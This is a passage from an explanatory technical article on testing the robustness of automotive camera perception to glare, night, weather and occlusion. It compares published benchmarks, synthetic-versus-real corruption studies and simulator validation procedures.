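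The target itself can cause saturation. The framework lists highly reflective surfaces among the causes, so saturation is one possible explanation for why reflective strips hid the dummy from two cars in the IIHS night tests.

The formulas also help assess Tesla's claim that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effects of glare. If the phrase means that the neural network reads the sensor's raw values, the method avoids losing detail in image processing. But it can't recover detail from saturated pixels or remove flare that the lens adds before the light reaches the sensor.

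Where glare falls in an image matters as much as how strong it is. In *Hidden Hazards* (2026), a driving model's collision score, where higher is worse, rose from 16.1 on clean images to 19.9 when moderate glare covered the hazard. With the same glare elsewhere, the score was 15.7. A test that places glare at random would mostly miss the hazard and make the model look safer than it is. Fog raised the score to 20.2, while rain and a simulated tunnel exit each raised it only to 16.6.

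Real glare, though, can reduce contrast even in parts of the image it doesn't touch, because the camera adjusts its exposure in response. Automatic exposure measures the average brightness of part of the previous frame and changes the exposure time, aperture or gain to bring the next frame closer to a target. Suppose the target is an average pixel value of 50, and headlights fill a tenth of the measured area with values of 255. The headlights contribute 25.5 to the average. If they stay saturated, the rest of the area has to drop from an average of 50 to about 27 to meet the target. A pedestrian outside the glare who differed from the background by 10 brightness levels would then differ by about 5.

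Automatic exposure can turn one kind of perturbation into another. Glare leads to underexposure, darkness leads to motion blur or noise, and the image saturates at a tunnel exit until the camera adjusts. *Learning to Sense for Driving* calls exposure a frequent cause of unstable segmentation, citing shadows, tunnels and glare. Adding a bright spot to a stored photograph doesn't reproduce the camera's reaction unless the software also recalculates the exposure, so testers need a real camera or a simulator that models exposure control.

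### Night, rain and headlights together

On a wet night, the camera needs a long exposure, which blurs moving objects and lets oncoming headlights saturate more of the image. The wet road reflects the headlights into the camera, and drops on the windscreen spread each one into a wider patch. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, an unlit pedestrian becomes harder to distinguish from image noise. Fog adds a glow around each lamp, which the framework describes as more pronounced against a dark background.

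Separate tests for darkness, rain and glare would miss these interactions. A camera might use a long exposure for darkness and a short one for headlights, but it can't use both settings for the same exposure. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association acknowledges that rain in the air and drops on the sensor cover can occur together, but treats them as mutually exclusive to keep its evaluation systematic. This is a reasonable way to find the cause of a failure, but a car that will drive on wet nights also needs at least some combined tests.

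According to the matrix, sodium street lamps make it hard to tell a yellow lane line from a white one. Increasing the exposure doesn't help, because the lamps emit almost none of the other colours the camera would need to distinguish the two lines.

### How far can the families be ranked?

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC, which contains real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored the detectors using mAP50, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

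The table shows the relative drop in score. The middle two columns are for YOLO11m, one of the five detectors, and the cars-and-people column was recalculated from the published class scores. The last column shows the drop in panoptic quality for Brödermann's camera-only model, which was also trained on bad weather and darkness.

| Condition | Five detectors | YOLO11m, all four classes | YOLO11m, cars and people | Brödermann's model |
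|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 24% | 14% | 7% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 24% | 4% | 14% |
| Night | 50–63% | 54% | 27% | 20% |

The 50% to 63% drop at night depends heavily on the results for buses and trucks. Mahin and colleagues weighted cars, people, buses and trucks equally, but the night images contained 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. YOLO11m's score for trucks fell by 91%, which accounts for a large part of its overall drop. Leaving out buses and trucks halves the night drop and almost removes the effect of snow.

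When the weather changed, the camera also changed and the roads were Swiss instead of American, so some of each drop may have nothing to do with weather. The near-zero result for fog could equally mean that the foggy scenes were easier in other ways, for example because they contained fewer distant objects.

Darkness still ranks first in every column, and it did the most harm to the performance of the production camera that Perez and colleagues tested. Training on night images seems to reduce the harm from darkness but not eliminate it. Real night photographs combine noise, blur, headlights and missing colour, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the harm each one causes.

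Whether rain or snow does more harm depends on the study and the objects counted. *Cityscape-Adverse* (2024) found that snow and strong sun harmed segmentation most, and rain and fog harmed it less, but it used photographs altered by an AI image editor, which may not match real weather closely. The labelling problem and the contrast formula are both good reasons not to treat fog as safe, even though its effect looks mild in all these datasets.

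Confidence scores may not reveal the losses either. YOLO11m detected 55% of people in clear daylight and 36% at night, yet its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell slightly from 0.021 to 0.014. Calibration error covers only the objects a detector reports, so it leaves out missed pedestrians. A system for detecting degradation therefore has to examine the image or the camera as well as the detector's output.

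This order omits glare, flare, flicker and lens aberration because the table's datasets did not measure them separately. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, found that fewer datasets label fog, snow, glare or wet-road reflections than label night and rain. Glare may still be harmful, since NHTSA lists it among the conditions in its Tesla investigation. The order also depends on where the camera sits. For an exposed reversing camera, water on the lens could easily matter more than darkness, because the car's lights can illuminate the few metres behind the car.

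## What happens when something blocks the view?

A parked van completely blocks the light from a pedestrian behind it, whereas fog and darkness only weaken the light that reaches the camera. Engineers call this blocking "occlusion", and the term covers four situations that change in different ways as the car moves.

| What blocks the view | Example | As the car approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Material on the lens or windscreen | Mud | The same part of every image stays blocked |
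| An object between the camera and the target | A parked van in front of a child | The hidden part changes and may clear suddenly |
| The edge of the image | A traffic light high above the car | More of the target disappears |
| Something covering part of the target | Snow on a road sign | The same part of the target stays hidden |

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association treats occlusion as one physical mechanism, in which light from part of the target never reaches the sensor. That is reasonable for a single image, but different kinds of occlusion need different tests because the right response differs. Mud on the camera can hide one pedestrian after another, so the system should detect it and warn the driver. A van may hide a child until the last second, so the test has to measure reaction time. Targets cut off by the edge of the image cause most trouble at close range, so a test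 that stops at the first distant detection would miss the problem. Snow on a sign doesn't clear as the car gets closer, so waiting for a better view won't help.

Benchmarks often mix these cases. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) separated people hidden by objects from people hidden by a crowd, but counted people cut off by the image edge as hidden by objects.

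### Dirt on the lens

In *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), Kumar, Brophy and colleagues added simulated dirt, water blur, scratches and haze to the camera images of nuScenes, a driving dataset. They also wrote software that removes or distorts radar and lidar data. Three perception models scored 14%, 15% and 28% lower on occluded data. The models perform different tasks, so these figures don't show which is most robust to occlusion.

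The severity scale is hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues set the strength of dirt and water blur by opacity, from 0.1 to 0.3, and measured how much each reduced the image's structural similarity to the original. The weakest dirt reduced it by 0.43, almost as much as the strongest water blur, which reduced it by 0.45. Dirt and water blur at the same opacity can therefore do very different amounts of damage. A physical measure, such as the share of the lens that dirt covers, would work better. The researchers acknowledge that their effects only approximate real ones.

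Dirt usually stays in place long enough for software to detect it, but testing that software requires reliable labels. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found imprecise labels in WoodScape, a dataset used to train and test such software. They also found data leakage, where information about the test images reaches the model during training and can inflate its score.

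### Damage to one part of the image

Damage in one region can also cause errors elsewhere in the image. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, measured this with 14 segmentation models. They used 500 street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, divided each into squares of 256 by 256 pixels, and damaged a random half of the squares. They then calculated two accuracies:

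$$A_{\text{in}}=\frac{\text{correct pixels in the damaged region}}{\text{all pixels in the damaged region}},\qquad A_{\text{out}}=\frac{\text{correct pixels elsewhere}}{\text{all pixels elsewhere}}$$

The table shows four of the models at the highest severity.

| Model | Undamaged images | Noise, $A_{\text{in}}$ | Noise, $A_{\text{out}}$ | Snow, $A_{\text{in}}$ | Snow, $A_{\text{out}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
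| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9% | 42.2% | 77.7% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| DDRNet23 | 83.2% | 13.7% | 59.8% | 18.5% | 65.1% |
| PSPNet | 81.6% | 15.6% | 59.8% | 11.6% | 60.4% |
| DeepLabV3 (ResNet) | 80.6% | 16.3% | 58.1% | 22.3% | 66.1% |

With noise in half the image, the last three models lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on the unaltered pixels, while SegFormer-B1 lost about three. DDRNet23 was the most accurate of all 14 models on undamaged images, so a buyer who tested only on undamaged images would have chosen a model whose accuracy drops sharply with this noise.

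SegFormer is a transformer, a type of network whose attention mechanism lets it use information from the whole image to process each part. The other three are mainly convolutional networks, which build up their output from neighbouring pixels. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues think attention helps SegFormer use the clean regions of the image.

An adversarial attack reversed the ranking. The attack altered only a small square in the centre of the image, with a fixed limit on how much each pixel could change, and accuracy was measured outside the square. With a square of 100 by 100 pixels, a transformer's accuracy fell from 73% to 25% at a limit of 16/255 and to 17% at 32/255. Convolutional models such as DeepLabV3 with ResNet lost much less accuracy, probably because a transformer's attention also spreads the attack's effect across the whole image. Moving the square to a corner made little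 difference to the transformers.

These attack figures are worse than any single altered camera image would produce, because the researchers ran three attacks on each image, aimed each new one at the pixels still labelled correctly, and counted a pixel as wrong if any attack had changed its label. This is a good way to find every weak pixel.

Averaging the outputs of one model of each type kept most of the resistance to attack at some weightings and reduced the errors from noise, but a car would have to run both models. If it can run only one, resistance to natural damage should usually matter more, because mud is far more common than pixel attacks on cars. The evidence for transformers is still limited, since the tests covered only two versions of SegFormer.

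### How much of a pedestrian can be hidden?

As an object hides more of a person, detection gets worse slowly at first and then quickly. Feifel and colleagues collected published results for detectors from 2018 to 2022 on CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for Cityscapes photographs. The miss rates in these results are averages over nine settings, which range from allowing one false alarm per 100 images to allowing one per image.

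| Share of the pedestrian visible | Miss rate, best to worst detector |
|---|---|
| 90–100% | 5.8–7.3% |
| 65–90% | 8.0–13.4% |
| Under 65% | 32.6–53.3% |

*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in KITTI, a German driving dataset, where a YOLOv8x detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones.

In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) measured in fine steps how detection declines as more of a person is hidden, using 820 pedestrians who were 0% to 99% hidden. Across seven detectors, correct detections generally began to fall sharply once more than half of the person was hidden, though for RetinaNet the fall began at about 30%. SSD and SSDlite were best at finding heavily hidden people, but they also produced roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster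 R-CNN, far too many for a braking system.

The main score usually reported for CityPersons leaves out anyone who is more than 35% hidden. Feifel and colleagues show that this can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car. The label "heavy occlusion" is also unreliable, because it starts at 35% hidden in CityPersons and at 80% in another dataset, EuroCity Persons. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) calls for future benchmarks to report results by the fraction hidden as well as overall.

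Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians whose joints had been labelled as visible or hidden. One detector, ALFNet, missed people with a hidden ankle about 31 percentage points more often than people with a visible one. For a hidden eye, the difference was only 4 to 5 points. Part of this gap may arise because an eye is often hidden when the person has turned away, while a hidden ankle may mean that a car is covering much of the body. Either way, the result is a concern on streets with parked cars, which hide the legs first.

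A system can sometimes identify when a person it has detected is partly hidden. Onyenweaku and colleagues compare two estimates of distance, one from the person's apparent height and one from the nearest surface inside the detection box. In one image, the estimates were 20.8 metres from the height and 13.6 metres from the surface, which belonged to an object in front of the person. Given a largely hidden pedestrian and a fully visible one, the method ranked the first as more likely to be hidden about 91% of the time. It works only on people the system has already detected, so it can't warn of a child who is completely out of sight.

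### Why a black rectangle is a weak substitute

The easiest occlusion test to run draws a black rectangle at a random place in a stored image. Most of these rectangles miss the hazard, as does most glare placed at random. For example, if a pedestrian 50 pixels wide and 120 tall stands near the middle of a 1000 by 600 pixel image, a randomly placed 200 by 200 pixel square covers the whole pedestrian in fewer than 4% of trials.

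A rectangle placed over the pedestrian is better, but it still doesn't look like anything on a road. A parked car has edges and textures that a detector can confuse with a person's outline. Mud on a lens is out of focus and often lets some light through, and water also bends light. A rectangle in a single image can't show how the view clears as the vehicle carrying the camera moves.

Training experiments give some indirect evidence. When Onyenweaku and colleagues trained YOLOv8x with simulated occlusion, its score rose by 4.1 points on hard KITTI cases but did not improve on CityPersons. The detector seems to have learned something about KITTI that did not carry over to hidden pedestrians in general. Black rectangles are still useful for quickly checking that a software update hasn't made a model much worse, or for simulating tape over part of a lens.

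Testers can get closer to real conditions by pasting cut-out images of cars, bins and hedges over the pedestrian's lower body, or by using a simulator in which both the car and the pedestrian move.

### Lorries, barriers and crests

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's framework describes what such moving scenes should contain. In its obstructed-view scenarios, surrounding vehicles, road structures or slopes block the view.

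For surrounding vehicles, the framework marks 24 positions around the car and identifies which ones another vehicle can hide. On a straight road, a lorry directly ahead hides only the position in front of it, but on bends it can hide others, making nine in all. The association cuts these to five. Where two hidden vehicles could make the same dangerous move, it keeps the nearer one because it leaves less time to react.

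Barriers within the road give 16 combinations of position and movement, and the association keeps nine of them. A crest can hide a vehicle until the car has climbed far enough to see over it. Where lanes merge at different heights, the slope can hide a vehicle in the next lane.

An annex turns camera occlusion into four tests:

- A vehicle cuts in while dirt covers part of the camera's view.
- The vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals another that was mostly hidden.
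- The car follows its lane while its target stays partly hidden.
- The car approaches a vehicle beyond a crest.

The annex covers how much of the target is hidden and for how long, and places the obstruction over the features that matter most for recognition. It also describes the risk of partial detections. Software that detects only part of a vehicle may misjudge its position, and tracking can turn that error into a wrong speed estimate.

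The hidden road users in the obstructed-view scenarios are all vehicles, so anyone testing pedestrian AEB has to add hidden pedestrians. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) points out that parked vehicles regularly create spaces that could hide a person completely, and that even a small space could hide a child.

### A child behind a parked car

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, when a child starts to appear from behind a parked van 11.1 metres ahead. If the car takes time $t$ to detect the child and start braking, the distance left when it stops is

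$$m=D-vt-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $D$ is the distance at which the child first becomes visible, $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ is its braking deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car covers 3.3 metres before it brakes. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 7.7 metres, so the car stops about 5 centimetres from the child.

| Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | Stops 1.2 m short |
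| 0.3 s | Stops 0.05 m short |
| 0.4 s | Hits the child at 15 km/h |
| 0.5 s | Hits the child at 21 km/h |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the car brakes at full force immediately. Feifel and colleagues instead allow 0.4 seconds for processing in their braking calculation and assume a much more slippery road, with a friction coefficient of 0.3. Under those conditions, the car would hit the child at about 33 km/h.

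The delay also explains why the hidden percentage in one image is a poor pass criterion. If the child is 30 centimetres wide from the side and moves out at 2 metres per second, they go from fully hidden to fully visible in 0.15 seconds. Suppose two systems each process 20 images per second. System A detects the child when half of the body is visible but needs six detections in a row before braking. System B detects the child only when 90% of the body is visible but needs just two detections in a row.

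If we ignore the wait for the next image, System A brakes after about 0.33 seconds and hits the child at 7 km/h. System B brakes after about 0.19 seconds and stops 1.3 metres short. A benchmark based on hidden fraction would rank System A higher. Confirming a detection over several images reduces false alarms, so System B might brake unnecessarily more often, and the test should count those false alarms too. The most useful measurement is the time from when any part of the child becomes visible to when braking starts, repeated at several speeds and distances.

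Driving more slowly can help before any part of the child is visible, when better detection can't. At 30 km/h, with the same 0.3-second delay and the same brakes, the car stops in 6.8 metres, leaving 4.3 metres to spare. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) simulated a planner that keeps track of the areas its sensors can't see. The vehicle detected a pedestrian between two parked cars from 6.5 metres away and stopped to let the pedestrian cross. With the delay and brakes in the example above, a car could stop within that distance only if it was already travelling at about 29 km/h or less.

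## Can artificial image corruptions stand in for real conditions?

A tester who needs 500 photographs of pedestrians in fog, all with 100 metres of visibility, may have to wait months. Software can add fog to 500 stored photographs in minutes and reproduce exactly the same fog after the next model update. Most robustness research therefore uses artificial corruptions. How much a manufacturer can rely on the results depends on whether it wants to compare models or approve one.

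### How ImageNet-C scores a model

ImageNet-C, the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, is the usual source of such corruptions. Its 15 types fall into four groups.

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

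Rain, glare and dirt on the lens are missing, and no type represents night as a whole.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. For a model $f$ and a corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the share of images that the model gets wrong at severity $s$. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, and lower is better.

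These scores are relative to AlexNet's errors. ResNet-50, a common network, has a corruption error of 66% in fog, which means it makes about two thirds as many errors as AlexNet. Its mCE is 76.7%. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained their own ResNet-50 and measured its error rate directly, finding that it misclassified 58.1% of the corrupted images. A safety engineer needs this direct error rate for each corruption.

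Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative version of the mCE, which first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the clean error rate fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative version did not improve. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because it was more accurate in general.

### Fog that ignores distance

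ImageNet-C draws its fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates a random cloudy texture without accounting for the distance to objects. In real fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car 10 metres away keeps about 74% of its contrast and a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22%. Fog added without regard to distance can be too thick over the car and too thin over the pedestrian, whom an emergency braking system needs to detect early.

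*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduced 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance to each point in the scene. The fog follows the standard physical formula and thickens with distance. For motion blur, the software turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through it and blends the resulting views, so nearby objects blur more than distant ones. For occlusion, the software moves the camera until another object hides the target, which looks far more natural than covering the target with a black rectangle.

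Most photographs don't record how far away objects are, but a neural network can estimate these distances. Kar and colleagues used 1,280 images of indoor scenes to compare corruptions made with estimated distances to corruptions made with true ones. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, so the estimates work reasonably well.

The evidence that the corruptions are realistic is weaker. The researchers compared their focus blur with blur made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program, and found a correlation of 0.80 between a model's errors on the two. ImageNet-C's defocus blur matched the After Effects blur less closely. But the After Effects images are also artificial, and the comparison didn't cover fog.

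The severity levels have no physical units either. Kar and colleagues set them so that, on a measure of structural similarity, the altered images differed from the originals about as much as ImageNet-C's do.

The density of artificial fog matters as much as the formula used to generate it. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark from the University of Mannheim, tested 61 object detectors and reports that they "seem to completely fail" in the 3D fog and both kinds of 3D motion blur. The five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested in ACDC's real fog lost at most 3% of their score. The two studies used different detectors and photographs, but the gap is large enough that a tester should check whether a person can find the objects in the artificial fog before blaming the detector.

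### Two studies with real photographs

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers in 213 settings. They wanted to separate robustness from general quality, because a better classifier tends to score higher on every test. They fitted a curve to 78 ordinary models that predicts accuracy on a new test set from accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is how far it beats that prediction:

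$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is the fitted curve. If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard set score 70% on the new one, a model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

The researchers then checked whether models with effective robustness to artificial changes also had effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for pixel attacks. Other natural test sets, including objects in unusual settings and frames from videos, led to similar conclusions. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several of these test sets, and at best it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from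 8.6 percentage points to 7.5.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, whose street photographs show ordinary weather. They list 26 combinations of model design and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), from UNet, published in 2015, to recent transformers. Each model labelled Cityscapes photographs altered by the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and then real photographs from ACDC.

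ACDC stands for Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. The "correspondences" are photographs of roughly the same scenes in normal conditions. The researchers scored both tests by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, averaged over classes such as road and person. The table gives the correlation across models between scores on the artificial and real tests.

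| Artificial corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Models' scores on artificial snow account for about 75% of the variation in their scores on real snow, but their scores on artificial fog account for only 12% of the variation in real fog. These percentages are squared correlations, which give the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other can account for.

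The match for night is poor because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes the whole picture brighter, while a night photograph is dark and may also contain noise, motion blur and headlights. Snow gave the best match of all, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that the artificial snow looks different from real snow to a person. How realistic a corruption looks is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts a model's performance.

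Artificial frost appears to predict performance in real fog better than artificial fog does, perhaps because ImageNet-C lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the whole image. But with only 26 models, the difference could be due to chance. Even if the models' results were independent, a standard 95% interval for the correlation between performance on artificial fog and in real fog would run from about 0 to 0.65.

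### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference between the studies is that Taori and colleagues controlled for general model quality and Agnihotri and colleagues did not. If newer segmentation models are better at everything, their scores on any two street tests will rise together. Among the ordinary classifiers in Taori and colleagues' study, accuracy on clean images alone predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

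A correlation of 0.759 therefore doesn't show that the corruptions add anything to a clean test. Showing that would require also correlating the models' ACDC scores with their scores on clean Cityscapes photographs. If that correlation were also about 0.76, a tester who wanted a rough ranking could skip the corruptions.

The real test images also differed greatly. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of the same kinds of object, with no deliberate change in the weather, so there is little reason to expect resistance to noise or artificial snow to help. ACDC contains real conditions that some of the corruptions imitate. Mintun and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an earlier conflict between Taori's study and another, suggesting that robustness carries over only when a network represents the artificial and real changes similarly.

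The results also depend on which models were tested. Taori and colleagues calculated their correlations on models outside the ordinary group, many of which had been trained specifically for robustness. Such training can raise a model's score on artificial corruptions without helping it elsewhere. The segmentation models were trained on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, so their results are weak evidence about a model that a supplier has tuned to do well on ImageNet-C.

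The two studies are compatible given these differences. For street scenes, the average over artificial corruptions gives a fair rough ranking of models without special training. It is least trustworthy for fog and darkness, two of the conditions that most concern a maker of braking systems. Particular corruptions may still be useful, since Taori and colleagues found that brightness and Gaussian blur predicted some results on natural images better than most other corruptions did.

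### A perfect correlation with a 30-point gap

Even a perfect correlation would not show that a model is good enough. Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Artificial fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 |
| B | 65 | 35 |
| C | 70 | 40 |

The correlation is exactly 1, so both tests rank the models in the same order. But every model scores 30 points lower in real fog. If the manufacturer requires a score of 60, all three models pass the artificial test but fail in real fog.

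Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on where the line starts or, as long as the line rises, on how steep it is. A manufacturer could therefore use artificial fog to pick Model C from the three, but not to approve it.

Across 61 detectors, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports a high correlation between scores on ImageNet-C's corruptions and scores on the 3D corruptions, but nearly all the detectors broke down on some of the 3D ones. Someone who tested only on the older ImageNet-C corruptions could have picked one of the better detectors without any warning that it would break down on some of the 3D corruptions.

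A manufacturer can estimate the gap by testing several models in both artificial and real fog. In the example, it would then subtract 30 points from the artificial score. That correction could fail for a model with a different design, camera or training set, so the version it sells still needs a test with real images.

### When the training resembles the test

Training can change the gap. Engineers often use data augmentation, which means training a model on altered copies of its images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their benchmark, and researchers usually leave those out of the training data, but Mintun and colleagues found that this precaution is not enough.

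In one experiment, some models trained on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a photograph, which looks like blur. These models did much better on motion blur than a model trained on clean images, although none of them had trained on motion blur. Models trained on images with altered colours showed no such gain.

To measure this kind of likeness, the researchers fed altered images into a network and recorded how its internal features changed. They defined the distance between a training method and a test corruption as

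$$d=\min_{a\in A}\left\|\,g(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[g(c)\right]\right\|$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the changes used in training, $g(a)$ is the average shift in features that the change $a$ causes, and $\mathbb{E}_{c}[g(c)]$ is the average shift for the test corruption. (They write $f$ for $g$.) The formula uses the nearest training example because a few similar examples are enough. When training mixed impulse noise with motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

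Mintun and colleagues then trained models with 512 combinations of nine basic changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, models tended to make fewer errors when the distance was shorter, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

They also built a second benchmark to test how much of the published progress would carry over to different corruptions. From 30 new corruptions, they picked the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C and adjusted the severities so that a model with ordinary training had about the same error rate on both sets. The gains in the table are percentage-point reductions in error compared with ordinary training.

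| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost almost all its advantage, while AugMix, which blends several kinds of change, kept more than half. The two methods were nearly tied on ImageNet-C but 4 points apart on the new set. Five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, which suggests that the new set is not simply harder.

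The same overlap makes one result for 3D Common Corruptions less impressive. Kar and colleagues trained a model with added focus blur, camera motion and lighting changes, and its error on the After Effects images fell by about a quarter. But those images tested focus blur, which the model had trained on. Its error on a set of ordinary photographs rose by about 4%.

Training on fog is sensible if a manufacturer's cars will drive in it, and a better score in fog is a real improvement. But if the same program generates the fog for both training and testing, the model may learn to handle only that program's fog. A supplier should therefore disclose which image corruptions it used in training, and the tester should use real fog or at least different software.

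### Can one family cover for another?

Testing every family is expensive, so a manufacturer might want to skip one after passing another. Mintun and colleagues give some support for this, since they found that the benefits of training spread between similar changes. But names are a poor guide to which changes are similar. In their experiments, frosted-glass blur behaved more like noise than like blur, probably because the software creates it by shuffling pixels.

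Passing a test in one family of corruptions is usually weak evidence about performance in another. Kar and colleagues measured how closely a model's errors under one corruption correlated with its errors under another. The average correlation was 0.32 between corruptions within ImageNet-C, 0.28 within their own set, and 0.30 across the two sets.

The Japanese framework's rule, which lets testers swap causes that share a physical mechanism, is a better starting point than names, but it still needs checking on the model itself. Before dropping the falling-snow test because fog covers it, a tester should run both at several severities and confirm that fog gives equal or lower scores. It would not be enough for both tests to rank models in the same order, for the same reason as in the three-model example. The tester should repeat the check if the supplier later trains on artificial fog, because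 the fog score could then rise while the snow score stays the same.

Glare is especially hard to cover with another family of corruptions, because none of ImageNet-C's types reproduces a bright light source that saturates part of the image and makes the camera change its exposure. Mintun and colleagues say that a driving system with good benchmark results might still fail on glare. They recommend holding back some dissimilar corruptions for a final test, as researchers already do with photographs. A test team could do this by not telling the developers which families it has held back.

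### Simulators and generated video

Simulators such as *UNDREAM* avoid some of these weaknesses because they build the whole scene, including distances and light sources. Generative video models such as Wayve's GAIA-2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer, both released in 2025, can generate driving footage in a chosen type of weather. The footage may include wet reflections or spray that nobody had to program.

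A model that generates test video may change the correct answer. If it removes a distant pedestrian while adding snow, for instance, the tester would mark the vision system's correct output as a miss. A written request to the generator for "dense fog" also does not specify a visibility in metres.

A tester can check the simulated fog against physics. In uniform fog, contrast falls by the same factor over each equal distance. If an object 20 metres away keeps 50% of its contrast, a similar one at 40 metres should keep 25%, and one at 60 metres 12.5%. If the object at 60 metres still has 40%, the video doesn't show uniform fog of any density, even if it looks convincing.

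The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association sets out a fuller procedure for simulators in Annex F of its framework. Engineers first compare the virtual and real sensors in good conditions, then add fog, glare or another disturbance. If they started with fog and the results disagreed, they couldn't tell whether the simulated fog or the virtual camera was wrong.

For cameras, the checks in good conditions have six levels:

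| Level | What engineers compare |
|---|---|
| 0 | The camera alone, using test charts for distortion, colour and response to light |
| 1 | The camera in the car, including its alignment, the windscreen, the headlights and image sharpness |
| 2 | Pedestrians, vehicles and lane lines seen from fixed positions |
| 3 | A car seen while slowly approaching it or moving away |
| 4 | An approach to a stationary car, as in a standard crash-avoidance test |
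| 5 | Vehicles cutting into the lane or leaving it |

From level 2 upwards, engineers compare simulated and real images, as well as the recognition software's output for each, such as an object's class, distance and speed. Checking only the output could miss two errors that cancel out. If the virtual lens is too sharp and the virtual fog too thick, the detection distance might match reality at one fog density but be wrong at all others.

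The annex also shows how to write a pass criterion for a simulator. For radar, the median detected position in simulation must be within 5% of the real one, and the strength of the signal reflected from a vehicle must be within 3 decibels. A simulator could therefore pass with reflected power about twice or half the real value. The association says its numbers are not definitive and treats the annex as reference material.

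Engineers can apply much of this procedure to generated video, but a generative model may have no separate lens or exposure setting to check at levels 0 and 1. In that case, they must rely more on the comparison with real images, and ACDC's paired photographs suit this well. A tester can take the normal photograph of a street, have the model add fog, and run the same detector on the result and on the real foggy photograph. The pairs don't match exactly because traffic moves between the two visits, so the tester should compare detection rates at each distance over many streets.

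## How severe should a test be?

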